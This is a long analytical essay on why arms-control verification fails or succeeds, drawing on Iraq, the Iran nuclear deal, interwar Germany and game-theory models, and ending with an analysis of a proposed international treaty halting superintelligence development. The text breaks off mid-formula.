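By May 1991, the United States had begun a covert programme to create the conditions for Saddam Hussein's removal. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which called for his overthrow and provided almost $100 million for it. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out that no other member of the Security Council had made regime change its official policy, and blamed the American policy for the Council's split over inspections and war.

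None of this proves that the United States preferred an invasion to verified disarmament. For more than a decade it wanted Saddam gone but would not fight a war to remove him. In 1991 it did not intervene when he used helicopter gunships against rebels, partly because it feared that Iraq would break up. In 2001 the second Bush administration tried to preserve containment with "smart sanctions", which would have eased restrictions on ordinary trade while tightening controls on military goods and smuggling. This effort suggests that the administration was not yet determined to invade. Coe reports that the administration failed twice to get the plan through the Security Council because it offered Iraq's trading partners too little.

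Critics accused the Bush administration of ignoring favourable inspection results, making unreasonable demands and pressing intelligence agencies for more alarming estimates. Coe thinks this behaviour makes sense only if the administration had already decided on war. But an official who sincerely expected Iraq to fool the inspectors would also have discounted their results.

An official who doubted the inspectors but wanted disarmament would have asked for wider access, more staff or more time, while one who wanted a new government would have seen further inspections as a delay. Blix said in March that he needed months, and the United States invaded within two weeks. Summer heat and the cost of keeping an army waiting were other reasons to hurry, so the timing doesn't show which motive led to the invasion. Internal records might, if they showed whether officials ever agreed on an inspection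 result that would have made them call it off.

Washington's last demand is stronger evidence. On 17 March 2003, President Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Iraq could not have met that demand by disarming or by giving inspectors unlimited access. Bush may have made it because he thought Saddam would never disarm, but by then the United States was no longer offering peace in exchange for verified compliance.

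Before the war, the Arms Control Association had proposed new inspections together with "enhanced containment", meaning tighter monitoring of Iraq's borders. It conceded that this would not change the regime and might provide less certainty than American troops in Baghdad. A government that wanted only disarmament could have weighed that uncertainty against the harm a war would do, but the plan could not satisfy a government that wanted Saddam gone, however well the inspectors worked.

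American preferences seem to have changed with the expected costs. During the 1990s the United States preferred containment to an invasion, but by March 2003 it preferred an invasion to any agreement that left Saddam in power. By then, better evidence of Iraqi compliance could have helped prevent the invasion only by turning Congress, the public or America's allies against it.

### Iran: a deal that one side could leave

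Iran offers a clearer test of whether verifying one party's compliance holds the other to an agreement. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. Although the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

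Trump objected that some of the limits in the Iran nuclear deal would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He also claimed that Iran had been dishonest about its past nuclear work. More accurate inspections might have answered the last complaint, but not the others, which were about the terms. Because the deal was not a treaty ratified by the Senate, he could leave without asking Congress. The remaining parties could not make up for the loss of American trade and finance.

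Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. War on the Rocks has since published articles on a further American war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, including one on its consequences for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

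Inspectors had given Washington reliable evidence that Iran was complying with the deal's central limits, but that evidence was useful only to a government that wanted the deal to continue. Iran's experience also gives other governments a reason to hesitate before they disarm, because even if inspectors confirm that they kept every promise, a new leader on the other side may decide that the original terms were not good enough.

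## Germany, 1919–1939: arms limits on a state that wanted to overturn them

Like Iraq after 1991, Germany after the First World War was a defeated country that had to disarm under the winners' supervision. Allied inspectors caught much cheating in the 1920s, but their governments did little about it. After 1933 Germany was also a revisionist state, meaning it wanted to overturn the existing settlement, not just to be safe within it. Better inspections could not have fixed the weak Allied response or changed Germany's aims.

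### What the inspectors found

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited Germany to an army of 100,000 long-serving volunteers and a navy of 15,000 men. Germany had to give up conscription, its general staff, tanks, submarines, poison gas and military aircraft, and keep its troops out of the Rhineland, the region next to France and Belgium. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission began work in 1920. Its officers visited barracks and factories and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns.

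Coe and Vaynman found that British officials thought this intrusive supervision worked, and so did the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany. As the Allies withdrew the inspectors, the British worried about whether they could still see what Germany was doing.

The commission found violations. In January 1925 the Allies told Germany that they would not leave Cologne on schedule, because it had revived its general staff in another form, trained short-term recruits and failed to convert its arms factories. They left a year later with some of these complaints unresolved. By then Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties, which mattered more to the Allies. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on Germany's secret military work in the Soviet Union, but the Allies withdrew the commission the following month. The League of Nations had the right to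 order further investigations but never used it.

Ignoring these violations was arguably reasonable, since an army of 100,000 could not have invaded France. But the officers Germany had trained and the aircraft and tanks it had designed became far more dangerous once a government wanted to expand the military quickly. Hitler came to power in January 1933. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription for an army of 36 divisions, so other countries did not need inspectors to detect the violations.

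### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, then a RAND Corporation researcher and later head of the US arms control agency, asked in *After Detection* (1961) what a government would do once it had caught another breaking an arms agreement. He warned that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether the violator gains in the end depends only on the political and military consequences (quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Inspectors can make exposure more likely, but even certain detection will not deter a violator that loses nothing by being exposed.

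His earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), divided the consequences of a violation into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically. It may take military measures to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement, or go further.

Germany faced the first two kinds of response in April 1935, when Britain, France and Italy protested together at Stresa and the League's Council condemned German rearmament. Britain and France also responded in the third way, by rearming, but they began late and moved slowly. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France could have responded in the fourth way, by driving them out, but it did not try.

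The third kind of response, like the loss of the deal in Coe and Vaynman's model, deters only a state that values the agreement. A state that preferred an arms race all along loses nothing by being caught and keeps whatever head start it gained in secret. Deterring it requires a response that leaves it worse off than if it had never signed, and someone must be willing to bear the burden of imposing that response.

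In the 1930s few people were willing to fight to enforce the Treaty of Versailles. Many in Britain thought its terms were unfair and saw no reason to go to war over them. French commanders told their government that acting in the Rhineland might require general mobilisation. In November 1936 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that if he had campaigned a few years earlier on the need to rearm against Germany, he would certainly have lost the election.

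Coe and Vaynman write that when monitoring is good enough, it does not matter whether either state is revisionist, because the other side will detect cheating and respond at once. The German case shows how much this argument depends on the response, which neither Britain nor France was willing to make in 1936.

### Counting ships and counting aircraft

Between the wars, governments also tried to agree on arms limits that would apply to every country. They succeeded only with large warships, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Coe and Vaynman point out that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear about a new battleship from one source or another.

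Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from its trained reserves. France insisted that any agreement to limit them include inspections. Britain refused inspections at home because they would have revealed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". At Locarno Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. The transparency–security trade-off therefore helps explain why there was no general disarmament treaty, but not why the limits on Germany went unenforced, since Germany had already let inspectors in.

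In June 1935, three months after Hitler announced that Germany was rearming, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany without consulting France or Italy. Germany could build up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's naval tonnage, and a higher percentage in submarines, which Versailles had banned. The argument for the deal was that Germany was going to build ships anyway, and a limit Britain could check was better than none. But the agreement rewarded a violation that Britain had joined in condemning two months earlier.

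Monitoring worked well enough for the main limit in the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which capped the German fleet at 35 per cent of British tonnage. It missed smaller violations, such as the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany reported at 35,000 tons but which displaced more than 41,000. But Hitler's acceptance of the limit revealed little about his intentions, because German shipyards would have needed years to reach it, and until then it barely constrained him. In January 1939 he approved a building plan that would have taken the fleet far beyond the limit, and in April he renounced the agreement.

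### Did Hitler want war in 1938?

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, got the French and Czechoslovak governments to agree to hand it over. When Chamberlain told Hitler this at Godesberg on 22 September, Hitler said it was no longer enough and insisted on a military occupation within days. War seemed certain until 28 September, when Hitler agreed to a conference. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy gave him the Sudetenland in stages over ten days. In March 1939 he occupied Prague.

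A good deal of evidence suggests that Hitler wanted a war. According to his adjutant's notes, he told his military chiefs in November 1937 that Germany would have to win living space by force, and that Czechoslovakia might be an early target. In March 1938 he told the leader of the Sudeten Germans to keep making demands that Prague could not satisfy. In May he signed a directive declaring his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action. After Munich he reportedly complained that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague. The historian Gerhard Weinberg concluded that Hitler wanted to fight in 1938, drew back at the last moment and regretted it.

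Some evidence suggests that Hitler did not prefer war, starting with his signing of the Munich Agreement. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler had no timetable for war and got his way by making threats and waiting for others to give in. On this view, the November 1937 meeting was mostly a manoeuvre in domestic politics, and any government draws up military directives before it threatens someone. Hitler also took Austria in March 1938 and Prague a year later without a battle, which would be surprising if he wanted fighting above all.

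Much of the disagreement fades once we distinguish a short war against Czechoslovakia alone from a war against Britain and France as well. Hitler seems to have preferred the short war to receiving the Sudetenland by treaty, and the treaty to the larger war. At Godesberg he probably still expected the short war. By 28 September the British fleet was mobilising, Mussolini was urging delay and German generals were warning of disaster, so he took the treaty. If this is right, the prospect of a larger war changed his decision, and no assurance about anyone's compliance would have.

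Jackson and Morelli accept that racial domination was one of Hitler's main objectives, but argue that the Munich agreement would have failed regardless of his character because nothing could hold him to it. A country that hands over territory to avoid a war cannot be sure that the other side won't come back for more. The territory handed over at Munich made this worse because it contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and Prague was almost defenceless without them.

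Jackson and Morelli mention research on one possible remedy, a continuous stream of concessions that always gives the aggressor a reason to wait for the next one. This could work with a leader who wants what is being conceded, but it would not have worked for long with Hitler if his aim was an empire in eastern Europe, because no British government could have kept giving him other countries' territory.

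### How states build trust

Chamberlain hoped that Germany was a dissatisfied country that would settle down once it got what it asked for. Many states that arm themselves are only frightened. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of how a frightened state can reassure others by making sacrifices. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out his model and tested it in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

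The model starts from the Stag Hunt. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, cheating alone 2, mutual conflict 1 and being cheated 0. Conflict here means an arms race. If the state thinks the other will restrain itself with probability q, its own restraint is worth 3q on average. Cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good when

3q ≥ 1 + q

which means when q is at least 50 per cent. A state that puts the chance at 40 per cent expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from cheating, so it arms, even though it would like nothing better than for both sides to stop.

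The first state worries that the other may not have these preferences. The table compares a security seeker with two types of state that would be worse to have as neighbours.

| Type of state | Mutual restraint | Cheating alone | Mutual conflict | Being cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security seeker (Stag Hunt) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploiter (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| State that prefers conflict (Deadlock) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

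Kydd's model has only the first two types. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other being a security seeker. Words can't raise trust much, because an exploiter would say the same things. An act can raise it if the act carries a risk that a security seeker would take and an exploiter would not.

Offensive realists doubt that a gesture can show a state is peaceful. They argue that if a gesture is safe enough for a peaceful state to make, an aggressive state can fake it at little loss. Kydd answers by having the states interact twice, with less at stake the first time. Both types of state lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only the aggressive one also gives up a gain by not cheating. There should therefore be some level of first-round stakes at which only peaceful states will risk cooperating.

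For example, suppose each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is a security seeker, and the first round matters half as much as the second. Gains and losses are measured relative to mutual conflict. A security seeker that restrains itself expects to lose 0.2 in the first round, because the other state will probably cheat. But if both restrain themselves, they will trust each other in the second round, and the chance of this is worth 0.4. Restraint therefore gains it 0.2 in total, while cheating in the first round would gain it only 0.1.

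An exploiter, by contrast, does better by cheating immediately, which it expects to bring 0.2. If it pretended to be peaceful, it would lose 0.3 on average in the first round and then cheat a trusting partner in the second, gaining only 0.1 overall. So only security seekers restrain themselves, and a state that sees restraint can raise its trust from 20 per cent to 100.

With these payoffs, the gesture works when the first round is worth between 40 and about 67 per cent of the second. If the first round is worth less, exploiters will fake restraint to gain more in the second, and if it is worth more, security seekers won't take the risk. When initial trust is only 10 per cent, the range is lower and narrower, between 20 and 25 per cent. Hitler's acceptance of the 35 per cent naval limit fell below any such range, because he gave up so little at the time that an exploiter would have agreed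 to it as readily as a security seeker.

When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game, intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted. But players with peaceful preferences cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and they remained quite unsure about each other even after the clearest signals. Low initial trust also did more damage than predicted. Governments have to read signals without knowing the payoffs, so they may do even worse.

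### Why reassurance fails with a state that prefers conflict

For the state in the last row of the table, restraint is worth q and conflict is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so conflict is better by 2 whatever the state believes about its neighbour. A signal that raises q from 20 to 100 per cent doesn't change the state's decision, but it makes an attack look more rewarding because the state now expects its neighbour to be off guard.

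Reassurance doesn't win over an exploiter or a state that prefers conflict. Verification backed by a credible threat to retaliate can hold an exploiter to an agreement, but retaliation would give a state that prefers conflict something it already wants.

A state that wants to overturn arms limits can send false signals while it is weak. In a private speech to German journalists in November 1938, Hitler said that circumstances had forced him to talk for years of almost nothing but peace. Concessions like those at Munich do eventually expose such a state's aims. After the occupation of Prague, Chamberlain stopped believing that Hitler's aims were limited and guaranteed Poland's independence. By then Czechoslovakia had lost its fortifications, its army and its arms industry, which passed to Germany.

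### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Kydd's contrasting example is the end of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years without asking for anything in return. The planned cuts included major reductions in Eastern Europe and along the Chinese border, according to the Wilson Center's record of the address.

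Some officials in the new Bush administration suspected Gorbachev of scheming to divide the United States from its allies, according to the introduction to a National Intelligence Council memorandum on the withdrawals. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's after the cut. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the cut was slightly under a tenth of the roughly 5.1 million people the Soviet Union had under arms, and that the country was already running short of recruits. The effect would depend on whether Gorbachev disbanded combat units or construction troops.

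These doubts were sensible. In Kydd's terms, they concern whether an aggressive Soviet government would have made the same cuts. It might well have dismissed half a million surplus conscripts, but it would have been much less willing to give up the forces it needed for a surprise attack. Gorbachev's cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with river-crossing and assault-landing units. The composition of the cuts is therefore better evidence of his intentions than the number of troops.

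The INF Treaty of 1987 combined inspections with reassurance. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* that it relied on trust Reagan and Gorbachev had already built. This seems right, since the inspectors could not have caught every hidden missile.

### Where a real preference for war comes from

A leader's appetite for risk can make a state prefer conflict, and Hitler was the only leader Fearon named as a possible example. In August 1939, Hermann Göring reportedly urged Hitler to stop playing for all or nothing, and Hitler replied that he had played that way all his life.

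A party that likes risk needs a larger share to accept peace. Suppose Fearon's two parties are dividing $100, with even odds if they fight, and one of them values half the money only a quarter as much as the whole. (In symbols, a share x is worth x² to him.) If fighting costs him a fifth of the value of the whole prize, he expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from it. He therefore needs about $55 to accept peace, since 0.55² is about 0.3. Without the taste for risk, he would accept $30. The other party, who also faces a cost of $20, will give up as much as $70, so they can still agree. If the cost of fighting falls by half for both, the risk-seeking party needs about $63 and the other will give up only $60, so no split will satisfy both.

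A lottery with the same odds as the war might satisfy a party that likes risk, but Jackson and Morelli note that this runs into the commitment problem, since the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

A leader may also value fighting for its own sake. Hitler described war as the test by which races proved their right to exist. A leader who believes that loses a chance to fight when he gains territory by treaty. But Hitler was willing to take Austria and Prague without fighting, which suggests that this motive did not outweigh everything else.

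The last reason a state may prefer war is that its leader takes the gains while others bear the losses. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli measure this bias as the leader's share of what the country wins divided by his share of what it stands to lose. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. A dictator who would take half the spoils but owns a tenth of the wealth at risk has a ratio of 5. The gains can include glory and power as well as money. The ratio can also be less than 1, for instance when a president would lose office after a defeat.

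Let p be a country's chance of winning, w its wealth and v its rival's wealth. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. A leader with bias B wants war when

BpGv > [C + (1 − p)G]w

Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain from victory is 20 and its expected loss from defeat and fighting is 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 2 doubles the expected gain to 40 and wants war.

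The rival can try to pay him to stay at peace. If he takes the same share of a payment as he would of the spoils, he will accept any payment of at least 20 − 30/B. An unbiased rival expects to lose 10 from the war, so it will pay up to 10 to avoid it.

| Leader's bias | Smallest payment the leader will accept | Most the rival will pay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none needed | 10 | peace without payment |
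| 2 | 5 | 10 | peace if they agree on a payment |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | no surplus left |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | war |

In this example, both sides know everything and could make binding promises, but with a bias of 5 they still fight. Verification would not help, because neither side doubts the other's compliance. Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if they can commit to it.

Replacing the biased leader would remove the problem, but Jackson and Morelli show that a country can benefit from having one. A leader who seems eager to fight gets larger payments from the other side, so when payments are possible, at least one country in their model will choose a biased leader. Hitler's threats won Germany the Sudetenland in this way, and his popularity rose with each bloodless success.

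Germans were much less enthusiastic about war itself. General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 because he expected an attack on Czechoslovakia to end in a European war that Germany would lose. When Hitler sent a motorised division through Berlin on 27 September, the crowds watched in silence. Some officers had planned to arrest him if he ordered the attack, but they abandoned the plan after the Munich Agreement gave him the Sudetenland without a war.

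## A halt on superintelligence when one side expects to win

A state may refuse limits because it expects to win the race they would stop, even if it doesn't share Hitler's aims. This problem is most severe for superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. Some who want to build it first believe it would let the winner dominate everyone else, while some who want to stop it believe it would kill everyone, including the winner.

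In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until scientists know how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

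### What the draft treaty would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition and encourage every other country to join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

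The main limits concern training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

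The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the treaty would ban new models of a size that companies were already building in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

Within 120 days, each country would have to place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single cluster below the limit could do little forbidden training. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory where they could not do so would have to stop making the chips.

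The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁴. The treaty would restrict research on more efficient training methods, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. To enforce this, the two countries would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They acknowledge that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

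If a country broke the rules, the council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a country from developing superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still use force if it resumed dangerous work.

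The need for consensus weakens these powers against the two countries that matter most, because the draft would let China and the United States each block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at the other's declared sites, and could act alone in an emergency.

### What the draft assumes about preferences

Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade them. They say that everybody would lose a race to superintelligence.

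Governments that accepted that a superintelligence would endanger even its builder would be in a Stag Hunt. They would still need verification, because each might suspect that another hadn't understood the danger or had changed its mind. The treaty's inspections suit this problem well.

The treaty relies on pressure and, in the end, force to stop a government that still thinks superintelligence would benefit it. This might work against a small country. But the United States and China have to set up the treaty before anyone can enforce it, so at least these two must want a halt.

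The treaty also sets the same compute limits for both sides, although one may start ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government terrified of superintelligence might give up a lead of that size unconditionally, but one that was only moderately worried would probably want something in return.

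### An equal halt and an unequal race

An invented example, which does not come from Scher and colleagues, shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 0, while a catastrophe costs each country 1. A halt leaves a value of 1 for the two to divide. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of one. From racing, the leader expects

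0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62

and the laggard expects

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08

A halt that divides the value equally gives each country 0.5. The laggard would accept, but the leader would refuse even if verification were perfect.

The leader is not in Deadlock, however. Racing is worth 0.70 to the two countries together and a halt is worth 1, so a halt produces a surplus of 0.30. Any halt that gives the leader between 0.62 and 0.92 leaves both better off than racing. The leader's larger share might be a bigger allowance of permitted computing, a trade concession or more control over how development resumes.

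The surplus exists only because racing is dangerous. Without a risk of catastrophe, the two countries would be competing for a fixed prize, as in Daley's case of a lasting lead, and no halt could make both better off.

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Leader's share in a halt that suits both | Combined demand if both expect an 80% chance of winning |
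| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | no surplus | 1.60 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 1.24 |
| about 17% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.44 to 1.00 | 0.88 |

The leader becomes willing to accept an equal halt when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 17 per cent. This threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the example assumes it is only as bad as winning is good. If both governments thought it ten times worse, a risk of about 3 per cent would be enough. Scher and colleagues' 10 per cent is therefore a reasonable threshold for a government that has human extinction in mind, but a government thinking of a serious accident from which it could recover may not agree to halt at that risk.

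### A pause that preserves the lead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model of two states to argue that racing is not always a country's best choice. This challenges the usual objection to a halt, that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the model, each state decides once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is none. Racing against a pausing rival improves a state's chance of winning.

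Their "pause" differs from the equal halt in the example because one of the two states still wins eventually. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race keeps that chance when both pause. If the winner takes everything, this pause amounts to giving the leader 0.8 and the laggard 0.2, which is within the range that suited both countries in the example.

Roussel and colleagues derive the cost of catastrophe at which each state would stop racing. Let C be that cost, measured against a safe win worth 1. Let W be the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well. P is the state's own chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and b measures the boost from racing alone. If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when

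C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

A similar formula applies when the rival is racing. The table below gives the results when s is 0.85, the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (b = 0.75).

| Cost of catastrophe (safe win = 1) | Evenly matched states | One state has an 80% chance, the other 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Both race | Both race |
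| 0.5 | Both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 1.5 | Each pauses if it expects the other to | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The leader now pauses more readily than the laggard, because a pause removes the danger and preserves its lead. The laggard has little to lose and races in the hope of overtaking. Verification would be valuable to evenly matched states in the third row, which are in a Stag Hunt, but much less useful where only the laggard races. As with tit-for-tat in Chicken, the laggard would have no retaliation to fear, because the leader would rather pause than race too, even after seeing the laggard race.

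Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies in several ways. States decide only once, so neither can respond when it catches the other racing, and both share the same view of how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the comparison with an equal halt does not depend on the exact numbers. The state that is ahead may refuse a halt that erases its lead, and the other may refuse if the lead stays in place, so they have to agree on what each will receive before monitoring can help much.

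### When both sides expect to win

So far the two countries have agreed about who is ahead. If each instead believes that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 0.62 in the original example. Together they demand at least 1.24, but a halt gives them only 1 to divide. No deal is acceptable to both unless they both think the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent.

Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides expect to win. Fearon thought rational states should avoid this mistake, but governments could easily make it with AI. Companies keep their best results secret, and each government knows more about its own programmes than its rival's. One government might also believe that better chips will decide the race, while the other expects electricity and factories to matter more.

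Checking that both sides are keeping a treaty would not settle a disagreement about who would have won without it. To settle that, the governments would have to disclose how capable their AI systems are and how quickly those systems are improving. This would reveal more than most inspections would, and the information would be more useful to a rival.

Disclosure could also spoil a deal. Suppose neither country knows who is ahead, so each gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.35 from racing, and both would accept an equal halt. If they exchange information and learn that one of them has an 80 per cent chance, that country will no longer accept less than 0.62. They could still reach a deal, but they would have to negotiate a new division. Roussel and colleagues also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, although they haven't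 yet included this uncertainty in their model.

Learning about a rival can make war more likely. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives the example of Britain in 1939. The more the British government learned about what Hitler wanted, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to peace, learning this should have made Britain readier to settle. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

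### Why compensation may not be believable

The example has so far assumed that the leader will receive its larger share, but Powell's main argument is about what happens when the leader can't rely on that.

He goes further than Fearon in arguing that, because war is costly, there is always some settlement both sides would prefer to it. Even if they can't divide the prize, as with a single position of world dominance, they could draw lots for it, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war. But no court can make a powerful loser accept the result.

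He then shows how one commitment problem can explain several kinds of conflict. Two parties share a stream of benefits over many years, and either can use force now to secure what its present strength would win. One party is growing stronger, so it needs to persuade the other not to use force while the other still has the advantage. It can offer everything it has today and promise concessions in later years, but once it is stronger it will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than it could then win by force. If its immediate offer and its believable promises are together worth less than the other side can secure by force now, the other side fights.

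An unrestricted race could take the place of war in this argument. The leader can race now, while it is ahead, or stop in return for compensation. If it stops, the laggard may catch up and then refuse to go on paying. Let L be what the leader could secure by racing now, R what the laggard could secure now, and R′ what the laggard could secure a year later. T is the total value of a halt, and δ is how much each side values next year compared with this year. In these symbols, Powell's condition for the deal to fail is

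δR′ − R > T − (R + L)

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus. Compensation fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Suppose the halt in the earlier example is worth 1 every year. With δ = 0.9, the discounted total is 10. If all the other values are ten times larger too, the leader expects 6.2 from racing now and the laggard expects 0.8, so the surplus is 3.

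If the laggard draws level after a year of the halt, it could expect 3.5 from a new race. The shift is 0.9 × 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.35, which is less than 3, so compensation can still work. If the laggard moves ahead and has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 5.3, and the shift is 3.97. The most it could believably offer, including all of its first year's benefits, would then be worth about 5.2 to the leader, less than the 6.2 from racing. With these numbers, the deal fails if the laggard's chance of winning rises above about 58 per cent within the year.

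### Which part verification could repair

Verification can reduce the part of the shift that comes from cheating. If the laggard could reach a 70 per cent chance only by secretly training models during the halt, monitoring that could prevent that training would make the compensation believable again.

Permitted activities can shift power too. A country could comply with every limit on training while building chip factories, then leave the treaty with a large advantage. Scher and colleagues anticipated this in their draft, which would let the council cap chip production and require both the United States and China to approve any sale of chip-making equipment. Inspectors can check such limits only if the negotiators think to include them.

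Inspectors can't make the laggard keep paying. They can report that it has stopped, but by then the leader may have lost the advantage it could have used to respond. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make a treaty harder to abandon. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let each shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences, or countries could keep important equipment on a third party's territory. These arrangements reduce what a country gains by leaving. But a switch that disables a rival's computers also gives an advantage to the side that uses it first, which could recreate Fearon's problem of the two gunslingers.

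The draft's ordinary rule for withdrawal would be harder to enforce against a superpower. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. China and the United States are much stronger, so forcing either to hand over its chips would be far more dangerous.

Without a halt, the leader might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but its rivals could not trust that promise because they could not enforce it once the leader had a decisive advantage. A rival that expected this might start a war while it still could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. It concludes that this would be very hard if they were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but more feasible if they had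 doubts, which the paper describes as the more realistic case.

Powell's analysis helps explain why doubt makes such a difference. When states care almost as much about the future as about the present, a declining state prefers war if

D(1 − d) > d

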